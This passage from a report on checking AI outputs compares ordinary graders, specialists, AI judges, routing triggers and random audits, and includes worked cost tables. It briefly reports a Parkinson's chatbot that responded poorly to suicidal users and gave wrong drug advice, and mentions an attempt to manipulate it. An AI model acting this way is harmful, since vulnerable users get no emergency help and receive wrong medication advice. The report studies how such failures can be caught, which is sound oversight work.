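Even a computation can depend on a human choice. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a way to check AI-produced research, gives the example of whether "natural numbers" include zero, which can determine whether a claim is true. Under the proposal, the responsible person chooses the interpretation before the check runs, or a published default applies, so that nobody can pick the one that is easiest to confirm.

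Checking usually takes more work as it goes deeper. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this as a rising curve, where early checks find the obvious errors and later ones require someone to redo the calculation or consult an expert. For a cheap product, it can be rational to stop early and accept the remaining errors.

Expert consensus is less conclusive than a source because experts can disagree or be wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on document work from financial services and found a mistake in the study's own answer key. The key classed a client as professional, although the client's figures fell below every legal threshold. Two models lost marks for being right, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Recalculating could catch this error, but Ahuja notes that no such independent check exists where a key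 depends on a legal judgment.

When only a later outcome can show whether advice was right, a project can have specialists grade the evidence and reasoning now, then compare their grades with what happens. Until then, a high grade means the advice looks sound to people who know the field, and adding ordinary graders won't show any sooner whether it is right.

### Hotel descriptions and "non-checkable" claims

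Whether a grader can settle a claim depends on which source they have. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied AI-written selling points for the hotel-search company trivago. In the study, 124 crowd workers compared 496 selling points with the hotels' descriptions and marked the errors. A claim was "incorrect" if it contradicted the description, "misleading" if it took something out of context, and "non-checkable" if the description didn't mention it.

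The workers marked incorrect content in 7% of the selling points, misleading content in 19% and non-checkable content in 20%. A non-checkable claim may well be true. If a selling point promises a rooftop pool that the description doesn't mention, a worker can't tell from the description whether the pool exists, but the hotel's manager would know. The best grader for such claims is therefore someone with a better source, who needn't be an expert in hotels.

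The other claims should have been easy for ordinary graders to check, since they could search the relevant text. But only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, one of which was a selling point claiming that a Dubai hotel had views across the Hudson River. Experts at the company then reviewed 60 of the passages the workers had marked, 20 of each type, and found no error in 32 of them. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error.

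The experts also estimated the business impact of the 28 real errors. They thought clients were unlikely to complain about 13, might complain about another 13 without asking for compensation, and would probably seek compensation or damage the company's reputation over only 2. These are only estimates, and the sample had equal numbers of each error type, so the proportions may not hold for all errors. Still, they suggest that the average missed error does little harm here. Using more attentive ordinary graders therefore seems better than having a specialist check every selling point, perhaps with extra care for incorrect claims, the error type most often rated as higher impact.

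### Novels and the response of readers

Grades for some qualities are supposed to measure the audience's response. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 keen readers to compare human and AI English translations of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Two people read both versions of each of the 15 excerpts, which were about 8,000 words long. They later compared the two versions side by side in short passages.

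The readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, which could easily be chance. They also preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons of passages, which is much stronger evidence. The two readers of each book chose the same version for only 6 of the 15 books. They agreed on 64% of the passages, and on 80% of those where both thought one version was significantly better.

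If two pharmacists disagree about a dose, at least one has probably made a mistake, but two readers who disagree about which translation is more absorbing can both be right about their own experience. Adding readers is therefore more like enlarging a survey than searching harder for an error. With only thirty comparisons, the true share of preferences for the human versions could have been anywhere from 44% to 80%.

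Cheaper graders would have given the opposite result, because all the automatic metrics that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including an AI grader, scored the AI translations higher. The readers cost about $4,000 in total, or $110 per book for about four hours' work plus a small bonus. That is a lot for 30 comparisons, but the readers measured something that the metrics apparently couldn't.

Readers' verdicts have limits too. The readers identified the AI translation in only 17 of 30 comparisons, yet in 28 of the 30 they believed the version they preferred was human. Their beliefs may have influenced their preferences, or they may have assumed that the better version must be human. They also compared only the English texts, so they could have liked an elegant sentence that changed the author's meaning. A publisher that cares about faithfulness still needs someone who can read the original.

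### Ranking two models or approving one output

Graders can be accurate enough to rank two models but not accurate enough to approve individual answers. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 70%. The graders approve 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. They then approve 84% of A's answers and 78.5% of B's. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.5, but A still ranks higher. However, 8 of every 84 answers they approve from A are wrong, which might be unacceptable if each approved answer goes to a patient.

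The ranking is still correct because the graders miss the same share of both models' errors. If B's errors are subtler and the graders approve 80% of them, B gets 90.5% approval and wrongly ranks higher. This could easily happen when one model makes mostly slips and the other makes mostly knowledge-limited errors.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal with AI graders on biology questions. Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5, but two AI graders put it about 12 points behind. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. Fiedler used human labels for each model's answers to correct the graders' verdicts. The best correction put Gemma ahead again but overstated its lead as 13 to 15 points. A project that ranks models should therefore check the graders' miss rates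 separately for each model.

Often the distortion is smaller. In *KnowVis* (2026), a test of image-generating models, people corrected an AI grader's mistakes on 50 images from five models, and the models' ranking changed only a little. But 50 images are too few to show that the mistakes would be harmless across the whole test.

Measurement theory has a formal version of this distinction. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) calculates two kinds of error, one for ranking patients and one for deciding whether a patient's score is above a clinical threshold. If a rater scores every patient two points too high, that counts only as the second kind.

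*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a bias of this kind in an AI grader. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten required points. Its total scores correlated at 0.92 with the true scores, so it ranked the answers well. But it gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points, while rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. With a pass mark of six points, its pass-or-fail decision was wrong for 10% of the answers. A project that approves individual outputs should check how often its grader credits missing points and rejects present ones, because a lenient grader's scores can still correlate highly with the true scores.

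Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, report a similar gap for AI graders of answers about images. On a scale from 1 to 5, a range had to span about three points to include the human score 90% of the time, so a score of 4 was weak evidence about any one answer. The ranking wasn't especially good either, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.46. Part of the uncertainty may have come from the human scores, since only one person rated each answer.

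Ranking isn't always easier, though. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests of social bias to ten leading models. A noisy test can show that models are biased on average, but no single test could rank the ten reliably. Misses shared across models tend to cancel out in a comparison, but random noise doesn't, and it can hide a small difference between two good models. More ordinary graders or more test questions can reduce the noise.

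### When the harm is severe and poorly known

Nobody can say exactly what a missed overdose costs, but often a project only needs to calculate the cost at which the best design changes and judge whether the harm exceeds it. In the worked case, adding a specialist to the crowd is worthwhile when a missed error costs more than about $1,170. An overdose that could put someone in hospital is clearly worse than that, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision.

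Higher stakes justify more checks. If a second specialist costs another $60 and misses errors independently of the other graders, adding that person is worthwhile when a missed error costs more than about $7,200. The threshold would be higher if the second specialist tended to miss the same errors as the other graders.

If people can't agree even roughly on how much harm missed errors would do, the project can set a limit on them and choose the cheapest grading design that meets it.

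| Design | Cost per output | Missed errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary graders | $6 | 62 |
| One specialist | $60 | 48 |
| Both | $66 | 10 |
| Both, plus a second specialist | $126 | 2 |

A limit of 20 missed errors per 1,000 outputs would require the crowd and one specialist, and a limit of 5 would require a second specialist. Setting the limit still requires a judgment about harm, but people may agree on a limit more easily than on a price for an injury.

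Researchers have automated this approach. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets a maximum error rate and divides the work among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and human experts at the lowest cost. In experiments, this cut labelling costs by about 79% while keeping errors within the limit. Kiyani and colleagues set separate limits for wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, which suits tasks where one mistake does much more damage than the other. In Ahuja's study, missing a name on a financial watchlist counts as a regulatory incident, while a false match only creates extra work.

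Severe errors need their own limit, because a design that catches every slip but misses every overdose may still have a low overall miss rate. The project also has to confirm that the design meets its limits on new outputs. Ahuja used a small set of cases to decide how much of each AI tool's work people had to review to keep wrong results to 1% or less. On new cases, 3 of the 20 tools that cited sources and stated their confidence exceeded that limit.

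Showing that graders rarely miss errors takes a lot of evidence. If graders catch all 60 planted overdoses, their true miss rate could still be nearly 5%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. A small project may be unable to run such a test, in which case it is safer to limit the harm a missed error can do. For example, it could let the AI explain how to take a medicine but leave the dose to the pharmacist.

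## How should outputs be routed between ordinary graders and specialists?

In the worked case above, a specialist graded either every output or none. A project can also use a tiered design, in which cheap checks cover every output and specialists see only the ones that seem most likely to need them. A service that answers medical questions could do this as follows.

1. Software checks every answer and attaches a note to each problem it finds.
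2. Ordinary graders, AI graders or both read every answer. They mark errors, give a reason for each one, and can choose "I cannot judge this" for any passage.
3. Rules called triggers send some answers to a specialist. One trigger might select every answer that gives a drug dose to someone with kidney disease, whatever the graders thought of it.
4. The specialist grades these answers before seeing anyone else's grades, then rules on the passages that graders flagged. If a second specialist disagrees, an adjudicator decides and records the reason.
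5. Specialists also grade a random sample of the remaining answers, including ones that nobody flagged. If they find errors there, the project changes its triggers.

Both the software and the ordinary graders would probably miss the wrong dose in the shingles answer. The answer would reach a pharmacist only because of the trigger for kidney disease.

Specialists can save time by judging single passages instead of reading whole answers. But a pharmacist who sees only the sentence about valaciclovir won't know that the answer also recommends ibuprofen.

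### When every grader passes the error

Calling a specialist when the graders disagree works for errors that some graders notice and others overlook, but it can miss errors that none of them can see, because the graders may then agree. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that three ordinary graders each flag 57% of effort-limited errors, 3% of knowledge-limited errors and 3% of correct passages.

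| What the three graders do | Effort-limited errors | Knowledge-limited errors | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass it | 8% | 91% | 91% |
| Disagree | 74% | 9% | 9% |
| All flag it | 18% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Sending passages to specialists when ordinary graders disagree catches most effort-limited errors. But graders disagree about knowledge-limited errors no more often than about correct passages, so this method finds those errors no better than choosing passages at random. Graders may also feel confident when they pass a knowledge-limited error, because nothing about it looks wrong to them.

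Something similar happened with an AI grader in a real tiered design. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated jAImes, a public chatbot in Germany. After the chatbot's first 129 days, an AI grader rated all 2,035 conversations and flagged 212 for human review, and user complaints added 12 more. A first reviewer passed 45 of these to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical problems. The neurologists then read 100 random conversations from the 1,803 that the AI grader had rated "good" and found critical errors in four.

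The errors in the flagged conversations differed from those in the "good" ones. Of the five problems in the flagged conversations, three were poor responses to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, and one involved an apparent attempt to manipulate the chatbot. The fifth was false information about a clinical trial, and the user had complained about that conversation too. All four errors in the "good" conversations concerned drugs. In one, the chatbot inappropriately recommended memantine for Parkinson's dementia, and in another it mistook a levodopa preparation for selegiline.

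These numbers are small, but they fit the pattern in the table, because a grader doesn't need to know neurology to see that the chatbot gave a suicidal user no emergency contact. The AI grader may also have had some of the same gaps in knowledge as the chatbot, because the company Mistral made both the grader and the model that drew the chatbot's answers from its source documents.

### Comparing the triggers

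A useful trigger sends specialists more of the knowledge-limited errors than a random sample of the same size would. A random 25% of outputs would contain about 25% of those errors.

| Trigger | What it depends on | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and stakes | Someone has listed the risky subjects | Errors in subjects that nobody listed |
| "I cannot judge this" | Graders know the limits of their knowledge | Errors in passages that seem easy |
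| A single flag | At least one grader recognises the error | Errors that the whole group lacks the knowledge to see |
| Disagreement among models | The models make different mistakes | Errors that the models share |

Triggers based on subject and stakes don't require any grader to suspect an error, so they are the natural starting point for knowledge-limited errors. Their main drawback is how many outputs they send to specialists. In Lange and colleagues' study, a rule that sent every conversation about medication to a neurologist would probably have included all four errors that the AI grader missed. But 46% of the conversations touched on medication, so the neurologists would have had to read about 930 instead of 45. A narrower rule could select only conversations in which the chatbot recommends a particular drug. Someone who knows the field should write such a rule, because an outsider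 may not know which details are risky.

Speed can also matter when the stakes are high. The AI grader in that study ran only after the 129 days had ended, too late to help the user whose suicidal thoughts had not triggered the emergency response. A rule for such messages needs to be applied during the conversation.

Adding an "I cannot judge this" option takes almost no effort. The option works best when unfamiliar terms or notation make graders aware that they lack expertise, and less well when an output states a drug dose in plain words. It might help to ask graders, "How did you check this dose?" If a grader replies that it sounded right, the project can send the passage to a pharmacist.

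Automatic uncertainty alarms have a similar weakness. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a trial in which patients talked mainly to an audio chatbot and a nurse stepped in when the system detected uncertainty. Researchers later identified 40 responses that were uncertain or potentially harmful, six of which the alarm had missed. Some of the 40 were only uncertain, so the alarm may miss a larger share of responses that are confident and wrong.

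Acting on a single flag catches errors that only one grader knows enough to notice, but it also produces many false alarms. If three graders each independently flag 3% of correct passages, an answer with 20 correct passages has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm. Sending the whole answer to a specialist after any flag would mean sending most answers of this length. Sending only the flagged passage, with the grader's reason, is more practical.

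### What disagreement among models reveals

Models know more specialised facts than most ordinary graders, so disagreements among models might be more informative. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested whether texts that divide models also divide people. Thirteen models, the three researchers (all doctoral students) and 165 crowd workers labelled texts from 14 political science studies. One task was to decide whether a United Nations speech treated climate change as a security issue.

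For two of the studies, five subject experts also labelled 20 texts each. Half were the texts the models agreed on most, and the other half were those they agreed on least. The table shows how often two people or models gave the same label.

| Agreement between | Texts the models agreed on | Texts that divided the models |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
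| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| An expert and a model | 90% | 56% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The labels were yes or no, so 60% isn't far above the 50% that two people would reach by flipping coins. The texts that divided the models were therefore hard for experts too. Crowd workers' disagreement didn't identify those texts in these two studies, although across all 14 studies crowd workers did disagree more about the texts that divided the models.

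However, this doesn't show that disagreement between the models is a sign of error. The researchers had no correct answers to check the labels against, and Nakamura and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions. If so, sending such a text to an expert may just replace an uncertain label with one person's opinion. Clearer instructions can help more. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement among the three students rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64.

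The study also can't show that models are right when they agree. On the texts where nearly all the models gave the same label, an expert's label still differed from a model's about 10% of the time. These differences could be mistakes the models shared or mistakes by the experts. The comparison covers only 40 texts from two studies, all chosen because agreement among the models was unusually high or low.

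By contrast, pharmacists would probably agree that the dose in the shingles answer is wrong. Models would disagree about it only if some of them detected the missing dose reduction.

There is better evidence that models share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had AI graders choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

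These figures imply that when one of two such models is wrong, the other is wrong too about 60% of the time. Comparing their outputs would therefore reveal only about 40% of either model's errors. But the two would disagree on just 6% or 7% of the items, so a specialist could review every disagreement with little work.

Adding a weaker model isn't clearly an improvement. In the same tests, the smaller models were right about 66% of the time, and their errors were only weakly correlated with those of the leading models (0.07). Comparing a leading model with a smaller one would reveal about 55% of the leading model's errors, but the two would disagree on about 35% of the items. Adding more small models also has limited value. Hossain and colleagues calculate that ten AI graders based on five small models provided as much statistical information as 3.5 independent graders.

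Paying for stronger models may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the graders' mistakes remained correlated after a switch to each company's more capable model. Disagreement among models is therefore worth using as an extra trigger for specialist review, but specialists also need to see some outputs on which all the models agree.

### What routing saves

The earlier cost example shows how much a good trigger is worth. Three ordinary graders still read every output, for a total of $6 per output. Triggers select 25% of outputs for a specialist, which adds an average of 0.25 × $60 = $15 per output. Suppose this 25% contains 70% of the outputs with knowledge-limited errors.

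The ordinary graders miss 0.016 effort-limited errors and 0.0455 knowledge-limited errors per output. The specialist sees 70% of the knowledge-limited errors and catches 85% of those, so 0.0455 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.0184 remain. If we ignore the effort-limited errors that the specialist also catches, the total is 0.0344 missed errors per output. As before, *L* is the cost of a missed error.

| Design | Expected cost | *L* = $100 | *L* = $1,000 | *L* = $5,000 |
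|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary graders | 6 + 0.0615*L* | $12 | $68 | $314 |
| Ordinary graders, with 25% sent to a specialist | 21 + 0.0344*L* | $24 | $55 | $193 |
| Ordinary graders and a specialist on everything | 66 + 0.0100*L* | $67 | $76 | $116 |

Using only ordinary graders is cheapest when a missed error costs less than about $550. Routing is cheapest between about $550 and $1,850, and above that the specialist should grade every output. If we also count the extra effort-limited errors the specialist catches, routing is cheapest between about $500 and $2,100.

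The range depends heavily on the triggers. If the selected 25% contained only half of the knowledge-limited errors, routing would be cheapest only between about $780 and $1,400. If the project chose the 25% at random, routing would never be the cheapest design, because it would be a mixture of the other two.

If a missed error costs $1,000, paying $60 for a specialist is worthwhile only if an output has more than about a 6% chance of a knowledge-limited error. In this example, the chance is 14% for the selected outputs and 2% for the rest. The project should use a lower threshold for subjects where errors do more harm.

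### Auditing what nobody sent

The 70% in this example is an assumption. To check it, the project needs specialists to grade a random sample of the outputs they wouldn't otherwise see.

Suppose the project grades 10,000 outputs. Specialists read the 2,500 selected ones, and in 300 of them they find knowledge-limited errors that the ordinary graders missed. They also audit a random 300 of the other 7,500 and find such errors in 6, or 2%. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.9% to 4.3%.

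Scaling that up to all 7,500 outputs gives about 150 with an error, and plausibly anywhere from 70 to 320. The triggers therefore selected about 67% (300 of 450) of the outputs with errors that specialists could find. The interval for that share is roughly 48% to 81%, so the audit is consistent with the assumed 70% but doesn't establish it. At $60 each, the 300 audits cost $18,000, or $1.80 for each of the 10,000 outputs.

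If the specialists had found no errors in the 300 audits, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 75 of the 7,500 outputs. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). The upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of audited outputs, so 100 clean audits would rule out only rates above about 3%.

Specialists miss errors during audits too. If they catch 85% of knowledge-limited errors, an observed rate of 2% suggests a true rate of about 2.4%. Mixing the audited outputs with the selected ones, without labels, would keep specialists from reading the audited ones less carefully.

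Lange and colleagues' audit found four critical errors in a sample of 100 conversations rated "good", which gives an interval of 1.6% to 9.8% for the error rate. The 1,803 conversations rated "good" would therefore contain about 72 critical errors, and plausibly between 29 and 177. The five problems found in the flagged conversations may have been a small minority of the total. Lange and colleagues warn against simply adding the five and the four, because the four came from a sample and the five from a review of all the flagged conversations. They have since rebuilt the chatbot, so its current error rate could be quite different. A project should repeat its audit whenever it changes the model or the graders.

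### Cochrane Crowd

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has used a tiered design with volunteers since 2016. *Working with a new kind of team* (Noel-Storr, 2019) describes how volunteers on the Cochrane Crowd platform read an article's title and abstract and decide whether it reports a randomised trial. They first complete 20 practice records. If four volunteers in a row give the same answer, that answer is final. If anyone gives a different answer or chooses "Unsure", the record goes to a more experienced screener, called a "resolver". About 15% of records need a resolver.

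Experts tested this system by separately classifying 6,041 records. The crowd wrongly rejected 4 records that reported trials and wrongly accepted 58 that didn't. Noel-Storr notes that the method needs questions with a right and a wrong answer, and that many of the volunteers work, teach or study in health.

Results on other tasks have varied more. The table shows the share of relevant studies the crowd kept and the share of irrelevant records it rejected.

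| Task | Relevant studies kept | Irrelevant records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying randomised trials | 99% | 99% |
| Studies of training in fetal heart monitoring, one resolver | 84% | 99% |
| The same task, two resolvers | 96% | 98% |
| Four rapid reviews about COVID-19 | 94–100% | 71–89% |

An adjudicator who works alone can undo what the first tier got right, as happened in the fetal monitoring task. Noel-Storr, Redmond and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review*, had 78 volunteers screen 9,546 records, with three matching answers required. For each of the 50 studies that belonged in the review, at least one volunteer chose "potentially relevant" or "Unsure", but the single resolver then rejected eight of them.

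The researchers repeated the task with 85 new volunteers and two resolvers, and kept a record if either resolver wanted it. The resolvers lost no relevant studies this time, but the volunteers unanimously rejected two, so the resolvers never saw them. The platform highlights keywords to help volunteers, and one of these records had a single highlighted word while the other had none. Noel-Storr and colleagues suggest that this may have influenced the volunteers. If so, graders can be unanimous because they share a habit, as well as because they lack the same knowledge.

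In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, the crowd missed at most two relevant studies per review. It also kept many irrelevant records, including 1,617 in a review of quarantine, which left more work for the experts.

### Hippocratic AI's clinicians

Hippocratic AI, a company whose AI agents talk to patients by phone, uses clinicians at every tier. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025), by the company's chief medical officer, describes how 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians evaluated 307,038 calls. When someone flagged a call, the company's own nurses reviewed it and passed it to physicians if necessary.

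The company says the share of correct medical advice from its system, Polaris, rose from about 80% in an early version to 99.38% in the third release. The share of advice that could cause severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%. These rates seem to depend on what the clinicians flagged, and Bhimani mentions no audit of unflagged calls, so the true error rates could be higher. A nurse may know much more medicine than an ordinary grader and still not recognise an unusual drug interaction.

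Neither organisation reports testing which errors in AI outputs ordinary graders all miss. Cochrane's volunteers classify abstracts of research articles, and Hippocratic AI's first graders are already clinicians. Neither organisation compares different triggers when each sends the same number of outputs to specialists. A project could do this by planting in AI outputs errors that take specialist knowledge to detect, then counting how many are in the outputs each trigger selects.
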